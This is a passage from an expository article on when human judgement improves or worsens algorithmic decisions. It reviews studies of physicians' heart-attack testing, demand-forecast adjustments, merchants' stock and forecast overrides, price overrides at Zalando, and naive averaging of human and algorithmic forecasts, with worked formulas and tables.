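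Physicians tested many patients the algorithm rated low risk, and those patients did not benefit. They also failed to test many high-risk patients. A physician who is paid for each test or afraid of being sued might test too many people, and one under pressure to save money might test too few. None of these incentives easily explains both errors, so the researchers conclude that the physicians were misjudging risk.

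Untested patients may have looked healthier in person than their records suggested, so the researchers also used a natural experiment. Physicians on some shifts order more tests than those on others, and patients don't choose which shift is on duty when they arrive. If physicians had good reasons that weren't in the records for leaving some high-risk patients untested, similar patients who arrived during higher-testing shifts should not have benefited from the extra tests. The comparison instead confirmed that physicians were testing too few high-risk patients and too many low-risk ones.

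Mullainathan and Obermeyer offer two tentative explanations. Physicians seem to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms that are typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Chest pain is useful evidence, but a physician who relies on it too heavily will over-test patients who have it and overlook heart attacks in patients who don't.

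## Forecasts, stock orders and prices, where outcomes are easier to observe

A soap manufacturer finds out how much soap it sold last month, whatever anyone had forecast. If the software predicted 600 cases and a planner changed that to 650, the company can score both forecasts against the same sales figure. This comparison doesn't require lenient judges, imputation or bounds, which help when outcomes are missing, as when a hospital sends a patient home untested and may never learn whether she was having a heart attack.

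The selective labels problem returns when the human decision affects how much the company sells. A shop that stocks 50 units can't sell 60, however many customers want one. If a manager cuts a price by 40%, nobody sees how many units would have sold at the 20% discount the algorithm had chosen. Researchers who study stock and price overrides therefore need experiments, while those who study forecasts can usually rely on company records.

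### Scoring an adjustment

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with what four companies actually sold. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the scoring rule and the detailed figures below, which may differ slightly from the published ones. It measures the effect of an adjustment as:

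change in error = 100 × (|adjusted forecast − actual| − |original forecast − actual|) / actual

A negative number means that the adjustment made the forecast more accurate. The table applies the rule to the planner who raised a forecast from 600 to 650:

| Actual sales | Original error | Adjusted error | Change in error | The adjustment was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | +8.6 points | In the wrong direction |
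| 610 | 10 | 40 | +4.9 points | In the right direction, but much too large |
| 640 | 40 | 10 | −4.7 points | Slightly too large |
| 700 | 100 | 50 | −7.1 points | Too small |

The adjustment helps whenever sales exceed 625, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A planner who adjusts in the right direction can therefore still make the forecast less accurate, if she moves it more than twice as far as she should.

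### Planners at four companies

The four companies were a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer, all based in Britain. Their software predicted each product's sales from its past sales, using simple formulas. Planners then reviewed the forecasts, usually in meetings with marketing, sales and production staff. The three manufacturers changed about 70% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10% of its weekly ones.

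| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that planners' adjustments lowered the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Downward adjustments reduced the error by about 20 points, but upward adjustments increased it by about 10. Fildes and Goodwin blame that increase on optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. About a third of the upward adjustments were too small, a third were too large and a third were in the wrong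 direction.

They also write that banning upward changes would have improved the manufacturers' accuracy by over 20 points. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Across all adjusted forecasts, the table implies a gain of about 9 points.

Even that probably makes upward changes look worse than they were. Because the measure divides by actual sales, predicting 200 when 100 sell is an error of 100%, but predicting 100 when 200 sell is an error of only 50%. The manufacturers' median error fell after upward changes, which suggests that a minority of very large misses accounted for most of the added error. Downward changes may also look better than they were. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company makes less of the product as a result, it may run out, and the low sales will make the lower forecast look accurate. This effect is probably limited, because the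 study used only forecasts for the next week or month, and the company may already have made the goods by then.

Larger changes to forecasts were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, 74% of the larger changes and 55% of the smaller ones were in the right direction. When they lowered one, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because making one takes nerve. Planners may have made some small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to adjust fewer forecasts as the meeting goes on and they tire.

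The retailer's planners often raised forecasts to avoid running out of stock, not to predict sales, which helps explain why their upward changes look so inaccurate. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover demand in all but an unusually busy week. This is another case of omitted payoffs, though the planners had never worked out how much spare stock was worth holding, and they still called the result a forecast.

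The planners' successes suggest that they had information the software's forecasts lacked. But better software could probably use much of that information, such as the dates of promotions. Some of the forecasts were also easy to improve. For the products that the retailer's planners adjusted, assuming that last week's sales would repeat gave more accurate forecasts than either the software or the planners did.

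Later evidence is similar. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when they were large.

### Merchants who refused to remove products

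A more accurate forecast is useful to a company only if it leads to better decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how overrides affected profit at an American car parts chain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The chain's software recommended removing products that were selling poorly from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

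For each product, the company randomly chose some stores where it would follow the software regardless of the merchant's decision, and let the merchant's decision stand in the others. Sales at stores that kept a product can show how well it would have sold at similar stores that removed it.

Over 12 months, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. For growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, overrides raised it by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because overrides lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. The gain on new products is better supported than the average loss, because it was clear in all of the researchers' checks, while the loss was significant only at the 10% level in several of them.

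The merchants had a plausible source of private information about new products. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, so an independent chain has few sales to base a demand forecast on. The manufacturers that supply the dealers know which parts are selling, and the merchants said in interviews that they often discussed this with suppliers.

But the gain doesn't prove that merchants knew which new products would succeed. Software that relies on past sales may remove new products too often. If so, a merchant who kept all of them, without knowing anything about them, could also have beaten it, and the company could get the same benefit from a rule that stops the software from removing new products.

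### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their overrides raised profit by 4.92% compared with letting the algorithm use its own forecasts.

The study's web appendix describes 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and separates the information in the merchants' changes from the noise. Let e be the error in the algorithm's forecast (the forecast minus actual demand) and a the merchant's adjustment. The adjustment changes the variance of the error by:

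var(a) + 2 × cov(a, e)

The first term is the extra variation that merchants introduce. The second is negative if they tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Here the first term was 2,361 and the second was −4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770. The average adjustment was close to zero, so merchants weren't just correcting forecasts that were generally too high or too low.

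These figures also show whether the merchants' changes were about the right size. Dividing the size of the covariance, 2,065, by 2,361 gives 0.87. For every 100 units that merchants moved a forecast, correcting the algorithm's error required a move of about 87 units on average. The break-even point is 50 units, for the same reason that the planner in the earlier example needed sales to pass the midpoint.

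The benefits were concentrated in a small part of the range. Kesavan and colleagues measured the mean squared error of forecasts for each type of product, adjusted for the number of stores under review:

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher total margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower total margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

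The differences for growth-stage and higher-margin products were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The top-earning tenth of products accounted for about two thirds of the profit gain, roughly equal to their share of the chain's total margin. The merchants' changes reduced profit in three of the lower tenths. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so they could probably have left many of those forecasts alone.

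Merchants improved accuracy about equally for products from large and small suppliers, but they improved profit more for those from large suppliers. A forecasting error costs little if the chain would have stocked the product anyway, but a great deal if it keeps a profitable product off the shelves.

The first experiment tested only refusals to remove products, and neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that merchants should supply forecasts and leave the final decision to an algorithm, although this would let a company use what merchants know about demand without relying on their judgement about stock.

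### Price cuts at an online fashion retailer

Price overrides can also be a mix of good and bad. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a deeper one. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they choose one discount for all countries, so they ignore differences in demand that the algorithm accounts for.

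The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The company compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and the experiment included only overrides that were likely to do badly on this measure. Blocking these overrides increased profit, and the gain was largest for those that scored worst on the measure.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. On average, revenue fell and profit didn't change significantly, but the overrides with the highest predicted quality had a substantial benefit. Blocking those with the lowest predicted quality seemed to raise profit again, but this time the effect wasn't significant.

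Hoffman and colleagues could not tell which of the hiring managers' exceptions were good, but Zalando could partly predict which price overrides would be, so it could block the worst and keep the rest. The profitable overrides don't necessarily reflect private information, though. The algorithm has built-in limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, and some managers may have done well by setting prices outside those limits.

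Salespeople who negotiate with business customers have more opportunity to learn private information, but they can also be inconsistent. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices, much as researchers had modelled judges' usual decisions in New York. They then showed each salesperson the price recommended by the model of that person. Profit was 11% higher on those quotes than on quotes without the recommendation, so greater consistency increased profit by more than any loss from private information the models lacked. In simulations, salespeople still did better than their models on unusual or complex quotes, which are the most likely to include Meehl's broken-leg cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

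### Averaging instead of overriding

A planner who has useful private information about only one of ten products should make a large change to that product's forecast and leave the other nine alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which people instead tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's at a constant weight, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call naive advice-weighting.

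Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of ten products and is exactly right about nine. The tenth will sell 160 because of a promotion the algorithm doesn't take into account. A planner knows about the promotion and correctly predicts 160. She has no private information about the other nine, and forecasts either 90 or 110 for each.

| Method | Nine ordinary products | Promoted product | Total error |
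|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Planner alone | 90 or 110 | 160 | 90 |
| Half of each | 95 or 105 | 130 | 75 |
| Override only for the promotion | 100 | 160 | 0 |

By averaging, she makes nine small changes that only add noise, and one change of 30 where she should have made one of 60. A different constant weight wouldn't help. If w is the weight she gives her own forecast, her total error is:

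9 × 10w + 60 × (1 − w) = 60 + 30w

This is lowest when w is zero, so the best constant weight excludes her input, even though she has information that could remove all of the algorithm's error.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested two remedies. In their second experiment, they told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This helped people judge when to depart from its forecast, and reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. In the example, the planner would ask how many extra sales the promotion will bring, and would change nothing for the other nine products.

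These are not field data, and the participants had no suppliers to consult or colleagues to impress. The company records only partly fit the theory. As it predicts, the manufacturers' planners made many small changes of little value. But naive averaging should also make well-informed changes too small, and about a third of the planners' upward changes were too large.

A company could try a similar remedy by asking planners to record, before they change a forecast, what they know that the software doesn't use. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they already recorded the reason for every adjustment, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.
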